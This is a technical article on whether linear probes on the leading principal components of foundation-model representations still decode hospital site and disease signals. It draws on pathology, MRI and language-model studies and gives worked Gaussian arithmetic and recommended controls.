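Kömen and colleagues ran the best-known truncation experiment in pathology in 2024, on the five lung cancer sites. They computed principal components for four foundation models and predicted the site from the first 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50. For UNI and Phikon, accuracy rose steeply and almost reached its full level with ten components, which are 1.0% of UNI's 1,024 and 1.3% of Phikon's 768. CTransPath and Virchow needed 20 to 30, and 30 components are 3.9% of CTransPath's 768 and 2.3% of Virchow's 1,280. Keeping the top tenth of the components would therefore have left site accuracy practically unchanged in all four models.

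The classifier used nearest neighbours, though, and so already depended mainly on the high-variance directions, which means that dropping the rest changes few of its predictions. Linear probes had identified the same sites more accurately, perhaps by using site information from later components. If so, truncation could reduce their accuracy more. Kömen and colleagues also computed the components from the whole dataset, including test patients, but this probably had little effect because they used about 250,000 patches and no labels.

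They next measured how well each component alone separated each pair of sites, using an AUROC with the direction chosen to favour separation, so that it ranges from 0.5 to 1. Many of the highest-variance components separated the sites well. Many other components also contained site information, in a pattern that differed between models, and the researchers concluded that this information would be hard to isolate and remove.

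Kömen and colleagues describe the site signal as more available than clinical information, but this experiment has no medical label to compare it with, because every slide in the lung set contains the same type of cancer. Their evidence for this claim comes from a separate analysis of CAMELYON16 that measured distances from one randomly chosen tumour patch. Within the same slide, other tumour patches were closer to it than normal ones. Tumour patches from the other hospital were about as far from it as normal patches from its own hospital. That fits a strong site signal in the high-variance directions, although it rests on a single reference patch for each model.

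More recent models show a similar pattern at the level of slides. *K-CLUE* (2026) measured what the first ten components of several frozen networks were associated with, in slides stained brown for Ki67, a protein found in dividing cells. For the pathology models UNI2 and Virchow2, all ten components were associated with which slide a cell came from. Some of that association could be biological, because slides differ in their patients as well as their preparation. The brown stain, which carries the medical information here, was strongest in the first component for four other networks. For HoVer-NeXt, the first component mostly tracked nucleus size (its correlation with the stain was 0.238) and the second tracked the stain (0.838). Keeping only the first component of HoVer-NeXt would have discarded most of the Ki67 signal.

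### Looking at disease and other attributes together

No published study seems to have run the complete test, which would train linear probes for site and disease on the same representations, first using all the components and then only a stated fraction of the leading ones. PathoROB's linear probes predict both hospital and tissue class, but from full vectors.

Souza, Stanley and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyTM*, came closest to this test. They trained a network to recognise Parkinson's disease in 1,817 brain scans from 83 centres and 23 types of scanner. Then they fitted logistic regressions to the principal components of its 768 features, one component at a time, to predict the disease and the scanner type. This shows whether the same component carries both signals, but it doesn't give a retention figure, because a probe on several components can combine weak signals that no single component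 reveals. Training on Parkinson's labels also probably gave the disease a larger share of the variance than it would have in a general-purpose model.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, made a comparable study of sex and race. They examined a foundation model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays and an ordinary network trained to detect disease in the public CheXpert dataset. They sampled 1,000 patients each from the Asian, Black and White groups, after resampling to even out age and disease. They used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each leading component to check whether two groups had the same distribution of values.

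In both models, the first three components separated patients with fluid around the lungs from patients with no finding. Glocker and colleagues also compared men with women and each pair of racial groups on these components, which made twelve tests per model. Ten showed significant differences in the foundation model and four in the disease network. The three components held 37% of the variance in the foundation model and 53% in the disease network. They took this as a sign that the foundation model represents more information unrelated to disease.

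A statistically significant difference in distribution may still be small, and these tests don't measure how accurately a probe could predict sex or race from the components. Some of the difference may also be anatomical. Glocker and colleagues then trained disease classifiers on the foundation model's features. Performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average over all groups. This gap is consistent with the differences in the components, but the study did not test whether those differences caused it.

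For site itself, the evidence from brain imaging comes mostly from plots. Tao and colleagues plotted representations from two brain foundation models in a few dimensions and found that scans clustered by site. In one dataset, one site was far from the others. It had used a different make of scanner from most of them and collected the signal in a spiral pattern.

### Truncation checks on language models

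Researchers who probe language models often keep only the leading principal components for convenience, and some have checked how this affects probe performance. Yao and colleagues used probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in social media posts. Keeping only the first 64 components changed the AUROC by less than one percentage point across models and layers.

They ran that check only on the simplest of their three probes, which scores a text along the line between the average rhetorical question and the average genuine one. They assumed the same would hold for logistic regression and a support vector machine, because the 64th component explained well under 1% of the variance and later ones explain even less. However, the later components can together explain a large share of the variance, as in the 1/j spectrum above, where the 64th holds 0.2% and the 936 after it hold 37%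 in total. Trained probes can also put large weights on low-variance directions, unlike the difference between two averages.

The two kinds of probe diverged in an experiment on a smaller model. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-1.7B was about to refuse a question or give a wrong answer. The line between the two class averages had 96% of its length in the plane of the first two principal components, compared with only 47% for the direction found by logistic regression. A probe using two components alone was still 86.9% accurate, while always guessing the more common class would have been 73.2% accurate.

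Kazei varied the number of components from 4 to 64, and the best accuracy for each of the paper's targets stayed within a five-percentage-point band. This supports using 16 components in the main experiments, but it doesn't show how much of a full probe's accuracy the leading components retain, because the sweep stops at 64 of 2,048 components and includes no full probe for comparison. Five points can also be a large difference. The probe for whether an answer was correct beat the majority guess by 12.4 points, so five points would be 40% of its margin.

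Which component carries a signal can depend on which token the vector comes from. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) took the differences between a language model's vectors for opposite versions of the same statement and classified them with one component at a time. On a dataset of statements about cities, the first component was 99% accurate when the vectors came from the answer word. When they came from the full stop, the first component was 51% accurate and the second was 97% accurate. On a dataset of comparisons, the same change moved the signal from the first component to the fourth, so keeping only the first three components would have preserved the signal at the answer word but lost it at the full stop.

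## Why accuracy survives or falls: the arithmetic, with a worked example

The accuracy a probe loses to truncation depends on how well the discarded components separate the classes. For two classes whose representations follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions, a short formula gives the exact loss.

### From class averages to accuracy

Suppose the two classes, such as hospitals A and B or tumour and normal tissue, are equally common and scatter in the same way around different averages. Along component *i*, λᵢ is the total variance, as before, and δᵢ is the difference between the class averages.

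Each class average lies δᵢ/2 from the overall average, so the difference between the classes contributes δᵢ²/4 to λᵢ. Scatter within the classes makes up the rest. The ratio δᵢ²/λᵢ therefore runs from 0, when the averages coincide, to 4, when there is no scatter within the classes at all. Adding up this ratio over the kept components gives

S(k) = δ₁²/λ₁ + δ₂²/λ₂ + … + δₖ²/λₖ

The best linear probe gives component *i* a weight of δᵢ/λᵢ, so it favours components where the averages are far apart for the amount of variance. Multiplying each weight by δᵢ and adding up shows that the average scores of the two classes differ by S. The variance of the score is also S, because each component contributes its squared weight times λᵢ, which is δᵢ²/λᵢ, and principal components are uncorrelated. The difference between the classes accounts for S²/4 of that variance, which leaves S − S²/4 within each class.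 The squared separation is the squared difference between the averages divided by the variance within a class:

D(k)² = S² / (S − S²/4) = S / (1 − S/4)

D is thus the distance between the class averages in within-class standard deviations. The probe's boundary lies midway, D/2 standard deviations from each average, so the share of images on the correct side is

accuracy = Φ(D/2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give the matching error rate, Φ(−D/2), as the lowest that any classifier can reach under these assumptions. A more flexible classifier would not help.

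In the toy example from the opening section, the stain axis has a difference of 10 and a variance of about 25.1, so S is 3.99. The cell axis has a difference of 2 and a variance of 1.09, so S is 3.67. The two values of S are close even though the stain axis has 23 times the variance.

### A representation with 1,000 components

Suppose a team keeps the first 100 of 1,000 components. The site signal is strong and lies almost entirely in those 100. The disease signal is weaker, and the table shows results for two places where it might lie. All the values of S are invented, and retention is based on accuracy above the 50% chance level.

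| Signal | S, all → kept | D, all → kept | Best accuracy, all → kept | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 3.2 → 3.1 | 4.00 → 3.71 | 97.7% → 96.8% | 98% |
| Disease, mostly in the leading components | 2.0 → 1.8 | 2.00 → 1.81 | 84.1% → 81.7% | 93% |
| Disease, mostly in the discarded components | 2.0 → 0.4 | 2.00 → 0.67 | 84.1% → 63.1% | 38% |

For site, D² is 3.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 16 before truncation, so D is 4 and the accuracy is Φ(2), or 97.7%. After truncation, D² is 3.1 / (1 − 0.775) = 13.8, which gives 96.8%. The two disease signals are equally strong in the full representation, so a probe on the full representation is equally accurate for both, and the difference between them appears only after truncation.

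A single small component can produce the last row. Suppose component *j* has variance 100/*j*, so the first has a variance of 100 and the 400th has 0.25, about 0.03% of the total. If the averages for tumour and normal tissue differ by 0.63 on the 400th component, that component adds 0.63² / 0.25 ≈ 1.6 to S, which is the full amount the truncated probe loses in that row. A probe using only this component would be 79% accurate. The same difference on the first component would add only 0.004 to S, and a probe using only that component would be 51% accurate.

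PCA ranks directions by their variance, λᵢ, while a probe's accuracy depends on δᵢ²/λᵢ. A large difference between hospitals adds variance, so it tends to rank high, but a subtle change in cell nuclei may not, even if it is highly consistent across patients.

### Small components that predict well

Statisticians discussed this problem long before anyone probed neural networks. In *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, Jolliffe (1982) objected to the growing practice of discarding low-variance components before fitting a regression. Several textbooks and papers had recommended this practice on the assumption that such components would rarely help with prediction.

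Jolliffe's clearest counterexample is about forecasting the height of the cloud base. Surface temperature and dewpoint (the temperature at which the air would be saturated) tend to rise and fall together, so their difference varies much less than their sum. But cloud height depends on humidity, which the difference measures. In data from Cardiff Airport for 1966 to 1973, the last principal component was approximately this difference. It accounted for 0.4% of the variance but was easily the best predictor of cloud height.

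The other three examples came from published studies. In one from chemical engineering, a component with 0.06% of the variance was among the important predictors. In a study of when the Indian monsoon begins, the smallest of ten components ranked third in importance. An economic regression needed two components with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance. Jolliffe chose these cases to show that small components can matter, so they don't show how often this happens, although he suspected that it was fairly common.

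A year later, Chang (1983) proved the corresponding result for classes in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture of Two Multivariate Normal Distributions*. Chang derived how the distance between two Gaussian groups depends on which components are kept, and showed that components with larger eigenvalues do not necessarily contribute more to that distance. In one generated dataset, the separation was concentrated in the largest and smallest components, so keeping only the top few would have lost part of it.

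Researchers still make the assumption that Jolliffe criticised. Yao and colleagues chose 64 components for their probes of rhetorical questions partly to reduce noise, citing a widely held view that a few components capture most of the variation relevant to a task. That may well be true of their data, but it needs checking for each task.

Recent work on language models gives reasons to check. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, projected the internal activations of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, onto their leading components and ran the later layers on the result. Eight of the 768 components held about 95% of the variance. Keeping only those raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 components, which held about 99.9% of the variance, still raised it to 145. This is a harsher test than truncating a probe's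 input, because the later layers could not adapt to the truncated activations, whereas the team trains a new probe for every *k*.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in instruction-tuned language models, the direction that determines the next token is nearly at right angles to the main axes of variance. The angle narrows to between 73° and 82° at the final layer. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, so this is better evidence that the two are not closely aligned than that the model separates them. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in predicting brain activity from a language model's embeddings.

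### Why simple features take up more variance

Truncation can affect site and disease differently because networks often give the features they learn unequal shares of the variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated these unequal shares in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained small networks on lists of 32 binary inputs to report two unrelated features. The easy feature was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even.

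The networks learned both features perfectly, as tested on held-out data. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on what this means for neuroscience, reports that in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. The 2024 paper also includes a small truncation test. With only the top two components, one of the networks still identified the easy feature perfectly, but it needed at least four to identify the hard one above chance. When the top components were dropped instead, accuracy held up better on the hard feature than on the easy one.

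This is partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Hard features can also be computed in more than one way, which seems to spread them over more directions. Features present in 10% of the examples also accounted for less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. A rare tumour type might therefore account for little variance even if the network recognises it reliably.

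Stain won't necessarily take up more variance than cell shape, even if it is easier to learn. Lampinen and colleagues also trained image networks to report the colour, texture and shape of objects. Colour took up the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape did in residual networks (ResNets), which have connections that skip over layers, even though they learned colour faster. When the images contained three objects instead of one, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in both types. These experiments show that a variance gap can arise without a difference in accuracy. They don't show whether stain or cell shape would take up more variance in most pathology foundation models, because those models aren't trained with labels for every feature, as these networks were.

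The gap can also make classifiers trained on the representation, including linear probes, rely more on easy features. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers to predict a label that the easy and hard features indicated equally well. When both features were highly predictive, linear and nonlinear classifiers relied more on the easy one.

A variable can also become easier to decode while explaining a smaller share of the variance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) compares three sizes of the image model DINOv3 on synthetic scenes. From the smallest model to the largest, linear probes recovered object positions better, while the share of variance explained by those positions fell from 26% to 17%.

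### Lost separation near the accuracy ceiling

An almost perfect probe can lose much of its separation with little effect on accuracy. If D falls from 8 to 5, D² drops by 61%, but accuracy only drops from 99.997% to 99.4%. Even then, the probe would have a two in three chance of making no errors on a test set of 63 patients, about the size of the one for the five lung cancer sites.

This tends to overstate how well the site signal survives, because site probes are often closer to the ceiling. In the worked example, truncation removes 14% of the site signal's D² and 18% of the first disease signal's. Measured by retention, the losses are 2% and 7%, which makes site look much more robust than disease even though the difference in lost separation is fairly small.

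Log-loss and the margin can reveal a fall in D even when the probe makes no errors. Log-loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the probe gave to the correct class. It rises when the probe becomes less sure of images it still classifies correctly. For an ideal probe, it rises from about 0.0001 to 0.017 as D falls from 8 to 5. The margin is the test images' average distance on the correct side of the boundary, in within-class standard deviations. It equals D/2, so it falls from 4 to 2.5. Log-loss also depends on how well calibrated the probe's probabilities are, so both measures are worth reporting.

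### When truncation raises accuracy

The formula so far assumes that the team knows the class averages and covariances exactly. In practice, a probe has to estimate them from a limited number of images, and every extra component adds something to estimate. Wang and Jiang worked out the cost for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier that plugs the estimated averages and covariance into the best linear rule. With *n* training images split equally between two classes and *p* components, where *p* is less than *n*, accuracy approaches

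Φ( D² √(1 − p/n) / (2 √(D² + 4p/n)) )

when both numbers are large. The term 4p/n comes from errors in the class averages, and √(1 − p/n) comes from errors in the covariance. Both effects vanish as *n* grows, which brings back Φ(D/2).

The next table applies this to the worked example, assuming the components come from a much larger set of unlabelled images. Each cell gives the accuracy with all 1,000 components, then with 100.

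| Signal | Unlimited training images | 20,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 97.7% → 96.8% | 97.4% → 96.8% | 90.9% → 96.4% |
| Disease, mostly in the leading components | 84.1% → 81.7% | 82.9% → 81.6% | 71.8% → 80.4% |
| Disease, mostly in the discarded components | 84.1% → 63.1% | 82.9% → 62.8% | 71.8% → 60.6% |

With 2,000 images, truncation raises accuracy for both site and the disease signal in the leading components, because the reduction in overfitting outweighs the lost separation. Retention is 113% for site and 139% for disease, so the disease signal now looks more robust, although the representation has not changed. The formula also treats images as independent, so 2,000 patches from a few dozen patients would behave like a much smaller sample.

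*Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses this trade-off for regression when one direction has more variance than the rest. Its model computes components from unlabelled data, then fits a regression to a separate set of labelled data. With plenty of unlabelled data and few labels, keeping very few components worked best. With little unlabelled data, the estimated components were less reliable, and keeping more of them was better.

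Wrong labels make overfitting worse. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, trained probes on frozen features of 5,000 everyday photographs in ten classes. With correct labels, keeping all the components was the best choice or very close to it. They then replaced 40% of the training labels with wrong ones. For one network, a probe on all 1,280 components was 49% accurate on correctly labelled test images, while a probe on about 60 components was 85% accurate.

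Most of that gain came from fixing a badly tuned probe. When Wang and Zhang chose the penalty using a small set of correctly labelled images, the full probe beat the truncated one in all six noisy settings they tried. The margin was 0.6 to 2.7 percentage points even when they also tuned the truncated probe. Retention well above 100% is a sign that the full probe needs a stronger penalty or more data.

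Label errors are also likely to affect the disease probe more than the site probe. A hospital's name usually comes straight from its records, whereas medical labels can be unreliable. In the Mount Sinai X-rays, for example, possible pneumonia was labelled as definite. A poorly tuned full probe would then underestimate the disease signal more than the site signal, so truncation could appear to preserve the disease signal better.

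## Controls that a truncation result needs

Suppose truncation barely changes the site probe's accuracy but sharply lowers the disease probe's. Pretraining may have made site more prominent than disease, but there are three other possible explanations, and each needs its own control. The scans may differ so plainly between hospitals that any network's representations would reflect the difference. The probe's accuracy may also depend on features of individual patients who appear in both the training and test data. Finally, any 100 directions might have done as well as the leading 100.

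### An untrained network

The simplest check on pretraining is to run the same images through the same architecture with random weights and train the probes again. If the new probes predict site just as accurately, pretraining isn't needed to explain the signal.

Rahbar did this in August 2026 with three versions of SwinUNETR, a network for 3D medical scans. One was pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, another on CT scans, and the third had random weights. The test scans came from two autism research collections, ABIDE-I and ABIDE-II, with six sites from each and no site in both. Rahbar trained probes for site, sex, age and autism diagnosis at five depths. The table gives average scores at the deepest one, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ABIDE-I scores are averages over 50 splits.

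| Network | Site, ABIDE-I | Best other score, ABIDE-I | Site, ABIDE-II | Best other score, ABIDE-II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on brain scans | 0.948 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Pretrained on CT scans | 0.926 | 0.19 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| Untrained | 0.956 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.44 |

The untrained network did at least as well as both pretrained ones. Chance in the choice of random weights doesn't explain this, because untrained networks of three architectures, each with three sets of weights, averaged between 0.92 and 0.99 on a subset of ABIDE-I.

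Rahbar also checked whether pretraining helped with sex, age or diagnosis. Two pretrained networks, three attributes and five depths gave 30 comparisons with the untrained network. On a single split, pretraining was ahead by at least 0.05 in five of them. Averaged over 50 splits, it was ahead by that much in only one, where the ranges overlapped, while the untrained network was ahead by that much in nine. At least four of the five single-split advantages were therefore false positives.

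Rahbar acknowledges that the comparison could have missed a real benefit of pretraining, because every network predicted sex, age and diagnosis weakly. Repeating the comparison with 4.6 times as many voxels raised the best of these scores only from 0.41 to 0.43. The site result is more secure because every network predicted site well, although both pretrained networks have the same architecture.

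These probes used full representations. Two networks can have equal site scores on all their components even if site accounts for more of the variance in one than in the other, so pretraining could move site information into or out of the leading components without changing the full score. The team should therefore truncate the untrained network's representations too and compare how much of its site score each network retains at each *k*.

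### The raw image

Another control is to train a probe on the image itself, usually downsampled. If this probe predicts site well, the site signal was linearly available before any network processed the image.

Rahbar shrank each scan to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, or 1,728 brightness values. A linear probe on those values scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex, and it explained 7% of the variation in age. These figures come from one split of 331 people, so the site score could easily be off by 0.05.

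We should expect the scan to contain the site information. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) point out that a language model's representation can't contain more information about a property than the sentence it was computed from. The same holds for a network and a scan. Rahbar's control also shows that the site information is already easy to extract, even from a very coarse image.

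The raw-image and untrained-network controls can give different results. In the middle of all three of Rahbar's networks, including the untrained one, probes explained 36–43% of the variation in age, far more than probes on the shrunken scan. Either the architecture made age easier to read or shrinking the scan removed detail needed to predict it. The results were reversed for functional MRI, which records brain activity over time. A probe on the raw correlations between brain regions explained 51% of the variation in age, but after a few untrained layers it explained almost none. Site also became harder to predict, but probes still scored 0.36 after five layers, down from 0.81. A pretrained functional MRI network could therefore outperform an untrained one at predicting age just by preserving information already in the input.

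The number of values in each input also affects the comparison. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, simulated probes for detecting whether a language model had seen a benchmark during training. When the number of control features grew from 96 to 1,200, a probe's accuracy on them fell from 65% to 57%, although the underlying difference between the groups stayed the same. Rahbar's shrunken scan has 1,728 values while the deepest layer has 768, so the comparison would tend to understate how well the raw scan predicts site.

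Shrinking a pathology patch that far would blur away the cells, so simple colour and texture statistics seem a better baseline. Howard and colleagues found that every such statistic they calculated differed between the hospitals that submitted breast cancer slides, and that stain normalisation had little effect on the texture differences. They didn't train a probe on these statistics, so we don't know how well the statistics would predict the hospital.

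### Shuffled labels

A probe retrained on randomly assigned labels should score at chance on new patients. A higher score means that information is leaking between the training and test data.

The best-known version of this control comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

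A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was 97.3% accurate on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The network's high accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

A control task gives each word a random label and uses the same label for every occurrence of that word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, but using the same label each time matters. The equivalent in pathology is to give each patient one random label and apply it to all of that patient's patches. The probe will then score above chance if the same patients are in the training and test data. Shuffling the labels patch by patch would hide this leak,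 because recognising a patient would no longer help the probe predict the label. Giving each slide a random label would be a useful check on de Jong and colleagues' results, which may have this leak.

With a clean split by patient, the control mainly shows how far scores vary by chance. Braun recommends retraining the probe after every shuffle. In the simulations, a test that kept the trained probe fixed and only resampled the items gave false positives up to 9% of the time, compared with about 2% when the probe was retrained. The number of shuffles also limits how low the p-value can be. In *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, Ndubuisi (2026) first used 200 shuffles, and all 44 tests gave the lowest possible p-value, 0.005.

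Beating shuffled labels doesn't show what a probe is using. Ndubuisi used frozen pathology models to predict the activity of four groups of genes in 285 breast cancer patients, and every prediction beat the shuffled control. For one group, which marks the basal subtype of breast cancer, the best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.493 with measured activity. But predictions based only on the proportions of tissue types on the slide, such as carcinoma and dead tissue, reached 0.469, and the difference was well within what chance could produce.

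Truncation also limits what a probe can memorise. When Hewitt and Liang restricted their linear probe to ten learned directions, accuracy on the real task fell only from 97.2% to 97.0%, but accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2% to 64.0%. The shuffled control should therefore be repeated at each *k*.

Comparisons with untrained networks also need care, because probes may reach similar accuracy by using different features. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe was 96.3% accurate on an untrained network and 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo. They inferred that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words. Rahbar's trained and untrained networks may likewise have equal site scores because of different features of the scans.

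### Random directions and discarded components

High retention may only mean that any 100 directions are enough to predict site. To check, the team can whiten the representation, so that every component has the same variance, and keep 100 random directions instead of the leading 100 components.

In whitened coordinates, S from the previous section is the squared length of the line between the two class averages. Projecting this line onto 100 random directions out of 1,000 keeps a tenth of its squared length on average. A site signal with S = 3.2 is left with 0.32, so

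D² = 0.32 / (1 − 0.32/4) = 0.348

accuracy = Φ(0.59/2) ≈ 62%

The table adds this control to the worked example, along with a probe on the 900 discarded components.

| Signal | All 1,000 | Leading 100 | Random 100, whitened | Discarded 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 97.7% | 96.8% | 62% | 56% |
| Disease, mostly in the leading components | 84.1% | 81.7% | 59% | 59% |
| Disease, mostly in the discarded components | 84.1% | 63.1% | 59% | 79% |

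Probes decode site far better from the leading components than from random directions, so the number of directions kept doesn't fully explain why site can still be decoded after truncation. For the disease signal in the last row, the leading components are only slightly better than random directions.

Random draws vary, so the team should repeat the control and report the spread. In this example, about 95% of draws would give a site accuracy between 60% and 63%. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), a study of language models, used random labels and random directions as controls and found that they differed more in spread than in average.

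Without whitening, random directions are a much weaker comparison, because high-variance differences dominate almost any mixture of the original numbers. In the toy example, a single random direction identifies the hospital with over 99% accuracy unless it lies within about 20° of the cell axis. In Wang and Zhang's experiments with wrong labels, unwhitened random directions gave roughly 40–75% of the improvement from keeping the leading components, so much of the benefit came from having fewer directions to overfit.

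Studies of text embeddings show why a random control is worth running. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), randomly chosen coordinates worked better for classification than the same number of principal components when at least eight were kept. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites another study in which removing up to half the coordinates at random did little harm. High retention in such embeddings would be weak evidence that the leading components are special.

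The discarded components need their own probe because retention doesn't show what they contain. If the leading and discarded components both predict site well, the signal is redundant, and a probe could still use either set if the other were removed. In the worked example, a probe on the discarded components identifies the site only 56% of the time, so there is little redundancy.

The total S can't exceed 4, because at 4 there would be no scatter left within the classes. This limits how redundant a signal can be. If the leading components account for 3.1, the discarded ones can have at most 0.9, which gives an accuracy of at most about 70%. Real representations aren't exactly Gaussian, so a probe on the discarded components may exceed that figure.

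The distance between class averages can't replace a probe on the discarded components, because it adds up the squared differences δᵢ² without dividing each by its component's variance λᵢ, and so understates what small components can contribute. Wang and Zhang used this measure when they found that the first 40 components held almost 99% of the squared distance between the averages of their ten classes of photograph. A probe on the discarded components could also test the assumption that Yao and colleagues made about components after the 64th. These components should be standardised before the probe is trained, because otherwise a penalty on large weights could suppress a useful signal.

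### A small nonlinear probe

To check whether a low disease score only reflects the limits of a linear probe, the team can train a small neural network on the same representations, before and after truncation. Rahbar's tables include this comparison only for site, where using a network instead of a linear probe made almost no difference. However, a linear probe seems more likely to miss information about disease than about site.

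An improvement from a nonlinear probe also needs a shuffled control. Hewitt and Liang also probed for grammatical links between words, and a small neural network was 92.3% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a simpler probe. But the network was 93.0% accurate on the random version of the task, so the extra 3.3 points may reflect its own ability to learn the task.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between information that a representation contains and a task that the probe has learned. They argue for always using the most accurate probe, since it gives the best estimate of how much information is present. That makes sense for testing whether site or disease information is present at all. But the truncation test measures how easily a linear classifier can use that information, so its main result should still come from the linear probe.

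### Age, sex and diagnosis

A site probe may be detecting differences between the patients at each hospital instead of differences between scanners. One way to check is to regress each number in the representation on age, sex and diagnosis, using only the training patients to fit the regression, then subtract the predicted part and probe for site again.

When Rahbar adjusted the representations for these three attributes, site scores in the deep layers kept 95–99.8% of their value. The score stayed at 0.94 for the brain-pretrained network, fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for the CT-pretrained one, and fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained one. Recorded differences between patients therefore explain very little of the signal, though unrecorded ones, such as how much people moved in the scanner, could still contribute.

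Scanning the same people at several sites would separate the effects of equipment from those of recruitment, but ABIDE has no such scans. Rahbar cites a 2019 study by Yamashita and colleagues that did this with functional MRI and found that both effects were about as large as those of the psychiatric disorders under study.

Adjusting for diagnosis can also remove part of the site signal if diagnosis and site are closely linked. In the toy example with the original mix of 900 and 100, the adjustment would shrink the average stain difference between the hospitals from 10 to 3.6. Balancing the data first avoids this.

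Another control is to hold the medical label constant. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, probed 11 frozen networks on white blood cells from four datasets, which came from different scanners. With equal numbers of each cell type, linear probes identified the dataset with an average accuracy of 99.7%, compared with 25% for shuffled labels. The average was still 99.0% within a single cell type, so differences in cell type can't explain the result. It might still reflect differences between patients, because the datasets didn't consistently identify patients and the researchers had to split the data by image.

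As a similar check on the medical probe, Ndubuisi predicted gene activity from scanner and image-quality measurements alone. The rank correlation was 0.211 for the basal genes but close to zero or negative for the other three groups. A pathology model that predicts basal activity might therefore be using some scanner information.

### What the controls change

Given the controls, the better explanation for Rahbar's first result is that site is easy to detect in the brain-MRI scans and that these networks preserve it whether or not they are trained. Without the controls, the result would suggest that pretraining had taught the networks to encode site. If site information comes from the scans rather than from pretraining, cleaner pretraining data alone would be unlikely to remove it. Developers would have to change the input images, train the network specifically to discard site, or remove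 site from its representations afterwards.

A classifier can use site as a shortcut whether pretraining made it prominent or the network passed it on from the input, so the risk to patients is the same.

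## What near-unchanged accuracy does and does not show

Once the controls are in place, the truncation test has four possible outcomes. The table applies only when both probes did well on the full representation.

| What survives truncation | Conclusion it permits | Conclusion that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Site and disease | A linear probe can read each of them from the high-variance directions | Site dominates the representation, or a classifier built on it will use site |
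| Site only | Most of the disease signal lies in lower-variance directions | The model has not learned the disease |
| Disease only | Most of the site signal lies in lower-variance directions | Classifiers built on the representation are safe from site shortcuts |
| Neither | Both signals lie mostly in the discarded directions, or *k* is too small | The representation holds neither signal |

The last three rows can all be misread by treating a signal that truncation removed as missing from the full representation. The full probes already decoded both signals, and a classifier trained on that representation can use every direction. The outcome also depends on *k*, since keeping enough components preserves every signal.

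No example of the complete test has been published, so the frequency of each outcome can't be counted. The nearest-neighbour results of Grisi and colleagues, which depend mostly on high-variance directions, suggest that both signals usually survive in pathology.

### When both signals survive

Near-unchanged accuracy for both probes shows that each signal can be linearly decoded from the leading components, but not how much of the variance each signal accounts for.

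In the representation with 1,000 components, component *j* has variance 100/*j*. If the whole site signal lies on one component, with S = 3.1, the best site probe is 96.8% accurate whichever component that is. Differences between the hospitals account for 10.4% of the representation's total variance if the signal is on the first component, and 0.1% if it is on the 90th. A team that keeps the first 100 components finds 100% retention in both cases.

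Near-unchanged accuracy after truncation also doesn't show that the site and disease signals are separate. The two probes could rely on the same directions, so trying to remove one signal would damage the other. Nor does the accuracy show that a classifier uses either signal.

### Checking whether the two signals overlap

One check is the angle between the weights of the site probe and the weights of the disease probe:

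cos θ = (**w**_site · **w**_disease) / (‖**w**_site‖ ‖**w**_disease‖)

An angle near 0° or 180° means that the probes use almost the same direction, and 90° means that their weights are perpendicular. But with 100 components, 95% of random pairs of directions lie between about 79° and 101°, so an angle of 85° is weak evidence that the network encodes site and disease separately. Noise in the weights also pushes the angle towards 90°. The team can estimate this effect by training two site probes on different halves of the patients and measuring the angle between them. If those two probes are 60° apart, an angle of 80° between the site and disease probes is little evidence that the network separates the two signals.

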